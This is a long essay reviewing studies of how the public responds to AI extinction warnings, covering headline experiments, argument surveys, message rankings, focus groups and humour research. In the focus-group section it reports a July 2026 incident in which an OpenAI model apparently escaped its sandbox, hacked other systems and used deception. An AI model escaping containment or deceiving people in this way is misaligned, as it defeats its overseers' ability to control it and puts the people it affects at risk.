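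Hoes and Gilardi describe the result as an increase in concern about catastrophic risks, but the question was about what AI might do, so it measured belief, not worry. In February the existential headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms. Some readers may have concluded that AI is powerful and so rated it as more capable of everything. Because the control group read nothing, comparison with it cannot separate this reaction from a response to the warning itself.

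In every group of the June experiment, people thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. Pollsters find the same order. But people rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is odd if the existential risks included anything like the end of humanity. Perhaps many doubted that a catastrophe would happen and could not set that doubt aside when asked to suppose it had.

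### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to extinction takes attention away from the harms AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the reasoning behind this complaint. Critics think extinction talk attracts hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. Together, these effects are supposed to prevent action on present harms.

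The hypothesis can also be applied to individuals, and experimenters can test that version with headlines. If people's capacity for worry is limited, those who have just read about the end of humanity should care less about biased hiring software. The closest result to this was in the May experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. After adjustment, this result only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In the larger June experiment, the estimate was slightly positive. The published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely.

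The May and June experiments also differed in two other ways that could have affected the results. Half of the May participants were British, and each person in May rated one statement of each kind, while people in June rated all of them. June is the better guide because it had more participants and more ratings from each, but this evidence alone does not rule out a small distraction effect among some people. The paper's title is a less accurate summary than Hoes's statement in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

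Hoes does not appear to have wanted to defend extinction warnings, which she called "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper online. If she had a bias, it was probably against the people her finding helps. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the result but criticizes the phrase "sci-fi doom" as inappropriate.

The experiments provide much less evidence about newspapers, funders and legislators than about individuals. Participants rated each risk on a separate scale and could rate them all highly, but editors and committees have limited space and time and must choose between them. The questionnaire also reminded participants of present harms. In ordinary life, a week of stories about extinction might distract people from those harms because nobody mentions them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*,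 likewise count the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but consider its effect on the public agenda, funding and regulators an open question.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, also doubt the institutional version. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply than the idea that fear attracted the investment. They also point out that many people who signed the CAIS statement do not share the executives' interests. These objections are fair, but they show only that the critics have not proved their case. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how much time or money institutions gave to present harms before and after a burst of extinction warnings, and rule out ChatGPT as the cause of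 any change.

### Written arguments, with and without replies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, showed about 570 Americans the reasoning behind extinction warnings, which headlines mostly leave out. It did this in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which Katja Grace posted in September 2024, calls this a "small and scrappy poll" that had no careful analysis or error checking.

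Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the texts argued for the risk, and the eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed beneath it. For example, one argument is that AI may help some people bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic. The objections in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* include that the same could be said of anything that gives people more power. After reading both sides, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling.

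When Grace and her colleague Nathan Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer again, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Something other than the missing counterarguments may have caused the reversal, because the two versions went to different people in different rounds, and the post does not say how people were assigned to arguments. The rise could also be due to chance, since a split as uneven as 20% to 15% among 500 people would occur about once in fifteen times even if upward and downward moves were equally common.

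The effect of counterarguments matters because people seldom hear an extinction warning without somebody disputing it. At the Harvard event in March 2026, however, estimates rose even though Kestin had presented counterarguments. Soares was there to answer him, whereas the counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey went unanswered. A commenter on AI Impacts' post suggested that future surveys follow each counterargument with a response, which would test whether this difference explains the results.

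The way people entered their answers also made a large difference. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used buttons gave much lower estimates from the start, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem normal. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, which Grace attributes to the difficulty of hitting the same spot twice. Buttons can hide real changes, since somebody who moves from 8% to 20% presses the same button both times. At least one reader also found the question itself unclear, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post that he wouldn't know what "substantially disempowered" meant.

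The text about music did little to raise estimates of the danger, as one would expect, though two of the real arguments did even less. Yet participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, probably because, as a commenter on LessWrong suggested, they were rating it as an argument about music. If so, a high rating for how compelling a message is may be weak evidence that it changes anyone's estimate of the risk.

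The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. People read that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". The median estimate before reading was 11% and the average was 24%, so the experts' number was reassuring for most people. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could also reassure listeners who had a higher number in mind. The CAIS statement appeals to expert opinion without giving a number, so this result does not count against it.

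The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human problems getting out of control, such as people with bad aims gaining power or AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile agent raised estimates less. Quinnipiac's respondents were likewise more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. But the differences between individual arguments are uncertain, because only about 45 people in the main round could have read each one.

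### What a small average can hide

An average rise of 1.3 points can result from larger individual rises and falls that partly cancel out. Suppose that 100 people read an argument and divide as in the main AI Impacts round, and that each person who goes up rises by 14 points and each person who goes down falls by 10 (these sizes are invented).

| Group | People | Change for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
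| Estimate rises | 20 | +14 | +280 |
| Estimate falls | 15 | −10 | −150 |
| No change | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100 | +1.3 on average | +130 |

The average would be the same if all 100 people's scores had risen by 1.3 points. These outcomes are very different for a campaigner, because in the first case the message persuaded 20 people but put off 15.

Some people may have lowered their answers because they forgot their first answer or misplaced the slider, rather than because the argument put them off. Some of the increases may have the same causes. Checking this requires comparing the readers with people who answered twice without reading a relevant argument. If 15% of that group also lowered their answers, there would be no sign that the argument put anyone off. Readers of the music text could have served as the comparison group, but the post does not report how many of them moved in each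 direction.

The effects that Hoes and Gilardi measured are also averages. A rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale could mean that 25 people in 100 went up one step, or that 40 went up one step and 15 went down one. Some people may have reacted against the headlines, and the average would not show it.

### Four texts for AI experts

People who work on AI may react differently from the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell explaining why advanced AI might not do what people want, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI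 that did not mention extinction.

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Those who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. His experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so it could detect only a large effect. Agreement with one of the main statements also had little room to rise, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

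Russell's text got the most favourable ratings, and Field concludes that warnings backed by an expert were received better than alarming scenarios. This seems to contradict the AI Impacts survey, where expert opinion did poorly, but the text in that survey reported what experts believe, while Russell gave reasons. Field's four texts also differed in author, subject and vividness, so even a clear difference in ratings would not have shown which of these caused it.

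Small experiments can suggest an effect that doesn't exist. *Effective AI Outreach*, which argues for a mass movement on AI risk, reports that short explainers influenced concern and support for regulation in a sample of 100 people. In an experiment with two groups of 50, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points.

### From attitudes to action

A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring what people do. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that assignment was random and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. On the index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction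 14.

The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably shows how the messages compare with one another. A score of 14 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the extinction message had little effect, and it may have made people more willing to act than reading nothing would have. Still, it scored lowest, which is evidence against leading with extinction to get the British public to act. Extinction also came last when Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked people to rank messages, though rankings are weaker evidence.

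By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is the most direct evidence of action in any of these experiments. However, the essay does not report the figure for each message, so the signatures could have come mainly from people who had read about the environment, or equally from every group. Social Change Lab planned eight conditions in its funding proposal. If it kept to eight, each had about 430 people, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the share who signed.

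The essay cites real campaigns to support the trial's findings. About 300 people attended a London protest held in February 2026 by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison adds little, because signing a petition takes a minute while going to a protest can take a day, and people in the town had a particular building to stop.

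Hoes and Gilardi also included a petition for responsible AI development among their 19 measures, but their article discusses only capability, likelihood and impact. Even a signature would show only what somebody does at the end of a survey, with the message fresh in mind. A campaign needs effects that last, and none of these researchers report asking the same people again weeks later. Participants also read only one text or a handful of headlines, while someone who followed the news in September 2026 met the warning many times, from several speakers, along with jokes and rebuttals. Repetition might strengthen or weaken the effect.

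These experiments also don't address most of the dispute over tone. None of them varied humour or condescension, and Hoes and Gilardi deliberately gave all their headlines the same sober style. None of the researchers attributed the same warning to different people, so the experiments don't show whether people believe it more readily from an executive, a campaigner or an employee who has just resigned.

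## Message rankings, focus groups and people's own reasons

Experimenters need a separate group of readers for each message they test, which gets expensive when a campaigner has twenty drafts to choose from. A ranking is cheaper because each person judges many messages. Focus groups and open-ended questions help explain why people dislike a message, which experiments and rankings do poorly. Researchers have used all three methods to study warnings about AI, and some advocates now cite the results as a reason not to lead with extinction.

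### A ranking of eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote three messages of similar length for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

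The researchers compared the 18 messages using MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. A respondent therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), usually alongside different messages. Respondents never had to put all 18 messages in order, and they couldn't give all of them high marks, as some people do on rating scales.

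Across all 1,063 people, each message appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose people pick a message as most compelling 1,100 times and least compelling 700 times. Its score is 400 ÷ 3,540, or about +0.11. Scores can range from −1 to +1. If people picked at random, every message would score close to zero.

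Jobs and children did best in the actual test, and existential risk did worst.

| Theme | Overall result | Results for particular groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Especially strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation between messages | Strong among over-65s and women; second among people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Moderate | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
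| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling, mainly because of one message | Stronger among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

The paper's abstract overstates this result. It calls existential risk the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results the theme ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among the youngest adults.

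Extinction messages' last place also shows only that they did worse than the other messages. Respondents picked one "most" and one "least" in every question, so the scores of the whole set average zero however good or bad the messages are. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction messages "fail to mobilize concern or action from the general public", but they had no comparison group that read no messages, so they can't tell whether extinction messages have no effect or just a smaller one than messages about jobs.

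The scoring also favours bland messages over divisive ones. In an invented example, people pick an extinction message as most compelling 20% of the times they see it and as least compelling 45% of the times, so it scores −0.25. A dull message that people pick as most compelling 10% of the time and least compelling equally often scores zero and ranks higher, although the extinction message was the favourite twice as often. This matters because a protest movement needs a committed minority more than it needs everyone's mild approval.

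Three messages are also too few to represent a theme, because a single message can shift the average. The mental health theme's average rises to zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." One clumsy sentence could have lowered the extinction theme's average in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

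Jobs came first in the American ranking, but it had no environmental theme, so it is unclear whether jobs would have beaten one. In Social Change Lab's British trial, job losses came far behind environmental harms. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, which may explain the British result. Extinction came last in both the American ranking and the British trial. Because the two studies used different methods in different countries, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

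Neither team was neutral about campaigning. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. All four want a public movement for AI regulation. They also accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious motive to make the claim look unpersuasive. But in their paper they argue for messages about everyday harms before reporting the test, which they then present as validation. Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, according to the lab's funding application, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. This background might have helped environmental harms rank first. Random assignment and a plan registered in advance limit such bias, but the researchers still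 chose the texts.

### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages, taken from psychological research on other subjects: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI.

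Their claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded that they will die become anxious and protect themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore catch people's attention but lead most of them to dismiss its message. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to face such a message, and so misjudge its effect on others.

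Psychologists have had trouble reproducing the central results of terror management theory. In a classic experiment from the 1990s, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. The Many Labs 4 project repeated this experiment at many laboratories with more than a thousand people and did not find the effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory dispute how the project's analysts chose which data to include, so the failure doesn't refute the theory, but it makes the theory a poor basis for advising campaigners. The experiment was also about loyalty to a country, so even a successful repetition would not have shown that people ignore a warning about a danger they might still prevent.

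The evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* counts against the explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches about AI and suicide surged in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. They recommend such stories because parents can easily imagine losing a child. But these stories also remind people of death, and more painfully than most statements about humanity do. Weapons of mass destruction, another deadly subject, also ranked above inequality and mental health.

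Most people greatly underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies repeatedly. Ten doublings, for example, make it 1,024 times as large. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that, as a result, scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development feel unrealistic to the public. This could explain why many people think the danger is distant. It can't be the whole explanation, because nearly two thirds of Americans already say AI is advancing too quickly, and some warnings, such as the CAIS statement, don't mention exponential growth.

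The lack of a personal connection fits the ranking best, since people can relate jobs and children to their own lives far more easily than extinction. Nuclear war is a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, affected public opinion although no viewer had lived through a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the devastation of the Second World War were still in living memory. This is plausible, but it makes the theory much broader, because most American viewers in 1983 had not been in a bombed city and knew about these events from school, relatives or newsreels. If that counts as a connection, people may need a real precedent more than personal experience of one.

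The paper also uses search data to argue that three years of extinction warnings did not engage the public. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when CAIS published its statement in May 2023 but remained rare, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the suicide stories of August 2025. These searches are an imperfect measure of engagement, because a worried person might type "AI risk" or the name of a signatory, and someone who has understood a one-sentence warning may see nothing to look up. The polling trend is also disputed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic as finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, write that such concern has held steady at around 60%.

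### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face story

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was the kind of real event that earlier warnings had lacked. The research firm Engagious happened to be testing arguments about AI on focus groups at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which parts they like and then ask about their reactions.

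In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the breach, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, participants no longer dismissed warnings of future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

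One reason for the difference may be that an executive's warning depends on his credibility, whereas the breach had already happened. A listener can believe that Altman is afraid without believing that he is right.

However, Engagious changed several things at once. Besides removing the executives and adding the breach, it acknowledged in the new script that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had rejected because they didn't think it was true of themselves. The replacement claim, that AI is dehumanising, scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive. To separate their effects, Engagious would have needed to randomly assign people to scripts with and without each change.

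Engagious does not name a funder or give the number of participants, and it describes the effect as "sizable" without publishing the dial ratings. Focus groups are usually small, and one confident speaker can sway the rest. The script for the other side, with its promises of rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, also contained what Engagious calls a wide variety of weak arguments, so the groups did not hear a serious rebuttal. The tests are good evidence that some people in both political camps found the breach alarming, but they can't show how many Americans would.

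Trippenbach and colleagues think that films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people imagine a loss of control, but worry that they also make it seem like a story about superheroes and villains. In Engagious's second round, participants themselves brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious believes that mentioning Hollywood gave them a familiar point of reference. Both may be right. A film on its own may make a danger look invented, while comparing a film with something in the news may help people understand the news. This is a guess, because Engagious always presented films and news together in that round.

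The tests also suggest that people need not believe in a catastrophe to support regulation. Already in the first round, participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks:

- testing of AI systems by the US Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents by AI laboratories
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
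- freedom for the states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives preferred these specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

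### What objectors to the CAIS statement wrote

Engagious led its focus groups through a long script, while Rethink Priorities showed people a single sentence, the CAIS statement, and asked for their reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It recruited another 1,101 Americans through Prolific in 2023 for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* and asked them to explain their answers. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. A comment could contain more than one theme.

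| Theme | Share of the 342 objectors |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm, for example because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

These percentages are shares of the objectors, so the 36% who mentioned other priorities were about 123 people, or one in nine of all participants.

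Many of them objected to CAIS comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", and others called the comparison extreme or unfair. Part of the trouble is the word "alongside", which can mean that AI is as serious as nuclear war, that the two are in roughly the same class, or only that AI belongs somewhere on the list of global risks. Someone who disagrees with the sentence because they don't think AI is as important as the other risks may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI. The comparison does help readers understand that CAIS means mass death rather than lost jobs. Whether that benefit outweighs the objections depends on how many people would misunderstand the sentence without the comparison.

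Objectors also brought up climate change, which CAIS had left out of its sentence. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems matter more (43% against 28%), often with climate change in mind. Adding climate change might satisfy these objectors but put off people who dislike climate politics. A campaigner could test this by showing one random group the sentence with climate change and another the sentence without it.

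One person who denied that AI would cause extinction was more afraid of governments using it against their own people. For such readers, the word "extinction" may weaken a message they would otherwise accept. Americans also differ widely in how likely they think extinction is. In earlier research summarised by Rethink Priorities (2024), their most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. A communicator who describes the danger as remote but serious would sound alarmist to people who put the chance at about 1% and complacent to many of those above the median.

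Many of the people who said AI was not yet a threat treated the weakness of current AI as reason enough not to worry, without explaining why the problem could wait. One person pointed out that Siri couldn't even take down text messages reliably. These comments show a gap in the argument as people had heard it. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparations must begin early, which a speaker can do without claiming that the danger is close.

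The Hugging Face breach counts against the claim that AI only does what humans program it to do, and it weakens the "not yet" objection. At most 30% of the objectors gave either of these reasons. The breach doesn't address the view that climate change matters more. Only about ten people dismissed the fear as science fiction, which suggests that the Hollywood problem was less common among objectors in 2023 than campaigners might suppose.

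None of the themes concerns the pain of thinking about death, but this is weak evidence against terror management theory, because people who avoid the thought without noticing would give some other reason, such as "other priorities". Rethink Priorities cautions that the stated reasons may be rationalisations, and that people might keep objecting even after someone had answered those reasons.

The same caution applies when people credit a warning with changing their behaviour. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll from September 2026 in which almost one in four British adults said stark warnings about a threat to humanity had led them to use AI less or stop using it. The great majority had only cut down. These respondents may have had another reason, such as bad results or privacy worries, and accepted the explanation the pollster offered.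 Usage records from before and after the warnings would be more convincing. Even if the answers are accurate, using a chatbot less is a private precaution that puts no direct pressure on a government.

### Present harms first, or extinction stated directly

These results support two strategies. Campaigners can lead with present harms and work toward regulation that also covers catastrophic risks, or state the extinction risk directly and use a concrete event to make it believable.

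The case for leading with present harms rests on the two studies in which extinction came last and on the support for regulation among Engagious's participants who did not fear a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over harms such as chatbots' role in suicide could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits, company liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent. After the death of the teenager Molly Russell, coverage focused at first on harmful Instagram posts, then moved to the platform's design. The resulting Online Safety Act covers much more than the original harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The essay also cites a counterexample, gun control in the United States, where long public pressure produced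 no comparable federal law.

This approach is weakest at moving people from the harm they see to the danger the campaigner has in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots, and that opponents could portray the campaign as a moral panic. The Online Safety Act broadened, but it still regulates online services, whereas laws against extinction risk would have to govern what companies build. Allies may also leave once their own concerns are met. More than 800 community groups in the United States are organising against data centres, according to the essay, mainly over water, electricity bills and noise. Such a group would achieve its aim if the company built its data centre in another state, but the AI trained there would be just as dangerous.

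In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues for speaking directly, on the grounds that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk or of what it would take to prevent superintelligence. Alfour, who devised the campaign group ControlAI's plan for taking the warning straight to institutions, thinks that policy organisations worry too much about persuasion and respectability when the main problem is that people lack information. Engagious's second round gives his view some support, because most participants had not heard of a breach that had been in the news for weeks, and telling them about it changed the discussion. In a pilot study by Wilson, who promotes public outreach on AI risk, 52% of readers said that a three-minute explainer on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned, though some may have given the answer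 they thought was expected.

Information doesn't explain everything, though. The objectors in the Rethink Priorities survey had just read the warning and rejected it, and conservatives in Engagious's research remained unconvinced after hearing that three executives shared it. Direct warnings seem to need reasons or an example. But an example such as the Hugging Face breach becomes dated, and a sceptic can accept that it happened and still doubt that AI could kill everyone.

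The dial tests are sometimes closer to the first strategy than their headline result suggests. Engagious began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the breach, and only then raised catastrophic risks, which included people using AI to cause mass harm or seize control as well as AI acting alone. It did not test a script that opened with catastrophic risks. The tests therefore support describing a real event before asking people to imagine a worse one, but they don't show that campaigners who can cite such an event can skip the present harms.

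The better strategy also depends on what the campaigner wants. Present harms may be enough to win support for safety tests, incident reports and a kill switch, and raising extinction could reduce that support somewhat. But someone who has heard only about lost jobs and lonely teenagers has reasons to ask for retraining and age limits, and little reason to ban superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. A campaigner who wants that ban has to explain the extinction risk, even if she doesn't begin with it.

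## Experiments on humour, simple language and being talked down to

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment that compares a serious warning about extinction from AI with a funny, simplified or patronising version of it. Similar studies have tested jokes about self-driving cars, human-like descriptions of chatbots, and frightening and hopeful articles about AI catastrophe. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of messages about climate change and health.

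An invented warning in four versions makes it easier to see what this research predicts.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Nobody has a reliable way to control such a system, and some researchers think it could kill everyone. Governments should forbid it until its makers can show that it is safe." |
| Joking | "Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The off switch will follow in a later update. Some researchers think it could kill everyone, which would at least clear the inbox. Governments should ask to see the switch first." |
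| Simplified | "Firms are making machines that can outthink us. They have no way to control them. We could all die. Governments should step in." |
| Patronising | "You won't follow the technical side, so leave that to those who can. All you need to know is that AI could kill everyone. Any sensible person must agree that governments have to stop it." |

### Jokes and message discounting

People may enjoy a joke about a serious subject without treating it as an argument, a response called message discounting. In *Using humor to engage the public on climate change*, Becker and Anderson (2019) measured it by asking viewers how much they agreed with four statements, including that the speaker "was just joking" and that it would be easy to dismiss the video as a joke.

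In one of two studies of American undergraduates published in 2007, 204 students read a message based on Chris Rock's comedy that criticised the role of the market in medical research. The researchers varied how funny the message was and whether they attributed it to Rock. Students gave the funny versions about as much thought as the serious ones but discounted them more. The funny versions were no more persuasive at first, but had become more persuasive a week later.

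Psychologists call such a delayed gain a sleeper effect. It occurs when a person hears an argument together with a reason to dismiss it, then forgets the reason sooner than the argument. If this happened with the joking version, a reader might dismiss it at first but think a week later that someone should check the off switch.

*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion and did not find support for a delayed ("sleeper") effect, so campaigners have little reason to count on one. Sleeper effects do occur when people dismiss a message for other reasons, such as learning that its source isn't credible, especially if the message is strong and they learn this after reading it. In a joke, the reason for dismissing the message is part of the message, so people may find it harder to forget the reason and remember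 the rest.

The immediate effects in the same analysis were positive but mostly small. Walter and colleagues expressed them as correlations (r), where 0 means humour made no difference. The last column below converts each correlation into a comparison between two people, where 50% means no effect, assuming equal groups and bell-shaped scores.

| Outcome | r | Share of the serious version's audience that the average member of the funny version's audience would outscore |
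|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | 0.13 | about 60% |
| Knowledge | 0.23 | about 68% |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | about 60% |
| Intention to act | 0.09 | about 57% |

Humour therefore increased what people learned more than it changed what they intended to do. This makes it more useful to campaigners introducing the argument to a new audience than to those who want people to write to politicians. The effects are not unusually weak, since summaries of research on persuasive messages commonly put the effect of a single design choice at about 0.1 to 0.2.

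Walter and colleagues also found that moderately funny messages persuaded better than barely funny or very funny ones, and that jokes related to the subject worked better on people already involved in it. In the invented warning, the off-switch joke makes a point about control, while the inbox joke adds no argument to the idea of everyone dying. If the pattern holds for AI, the off-switch joke would be the better one to keep, and it would be most persuasive to people who already follow the debate.

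In four experiments on advertisements for social causes, jokes made the serious message seem trivial even when the audience didn't find them funny. A failed joke can therefore trivialise the message without bringing the benefit of humour.

A joke's target may matter too. Becker and Anderson showed each of 141 students one of three two-minute videos. The Weather Channel's video gently made fun of both people who believe in human-caused climate change and people who reject it. In a video from the satirical site The Onion, an actor playing a climate scientist described how exhausting it was to fake global warming. The remaining students watched a news report about an accident at a fairground. Viewers readily discounted The Weather Channel's jokes, but they thought harder about The Onion's video and argued with it more.

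Taking sides may explain the difference, but this isn't clear, because the two videos came from different sources and The Onion's was more ironic and more biting. If it does, that is a reason to take sides when joking about AI, since a joke at the expense of AI companies would be harder to dismiss than one that also laughs at the people who fear AI. The result for arguing back is also hard to interpret, because the actor claimed that global warming was a hoax, and students who disagreed with him may have been defending climate science.

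Becker and Anderson cite other work in which satire had a stronger effect. People who watched a satirical weather report became more willing to contact officials or volunteer for a climate group. These were only stated intentions, but they show that audiences don't always dismiss a joke as "only a joke".

### Scientists who joke about AI

A joke also affects how people see the speaker. In *The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*, Yeo, Su and colleagues tested this in autumn 2020 with an invented scientist, Dr Jamie Devon, who posted cartoons on Twitter. They showed 2,212 Americans a conversation about AI that began with a drawing of self-driving cars. Some saw a version without a joke, while others saw cars that behaved like people, satire about the technology, or both.

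The jokes amused people, and those who were more amused said they were more willing to like or share the post. This link was stronger among people with a high "need for humour", who enjoy making and hearing jokes. Jokes about microbiomes (communities of microbes) also amused people, but jokes about global warming were not noticeably more amusing than the serious version.

Another analysis of the AI responses looked at how likeable people found the scientist and how legitimate they found the conversation as a source of science. The University of Georgia announced it under the headline *Using humor in communication helps scientists connect, build trust*, which overstates the finding. The research can't show that humour caused the better ratings, as Physics Today reports in *Humor helps convey science, study suggests*.

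The estimates suggest that the jokes did nothing for the scientist on average. All the ratings used seven-point scales. The cartoon that combined both kinds of humour raised amusement by 0.53 points, and each extra point of amusement went with a rise of 0.48 in likeability. That would add about 0.25 points. But among equally amused people, those who had seen this cartoon rated the scientist 0.32 points lower than those who had seen the serious one. The overall change is therefore:

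0.53 × 0.48 − 0.32 ≈ −0.07

The same calculation gives about −0.04 for each of the other two cartoons. For legitimacy, the overall changes range from −0.05 to −0.17. People who were amused liked the scientist more, but adding a joke did not make the scientist more likeable to the audience as a whole.

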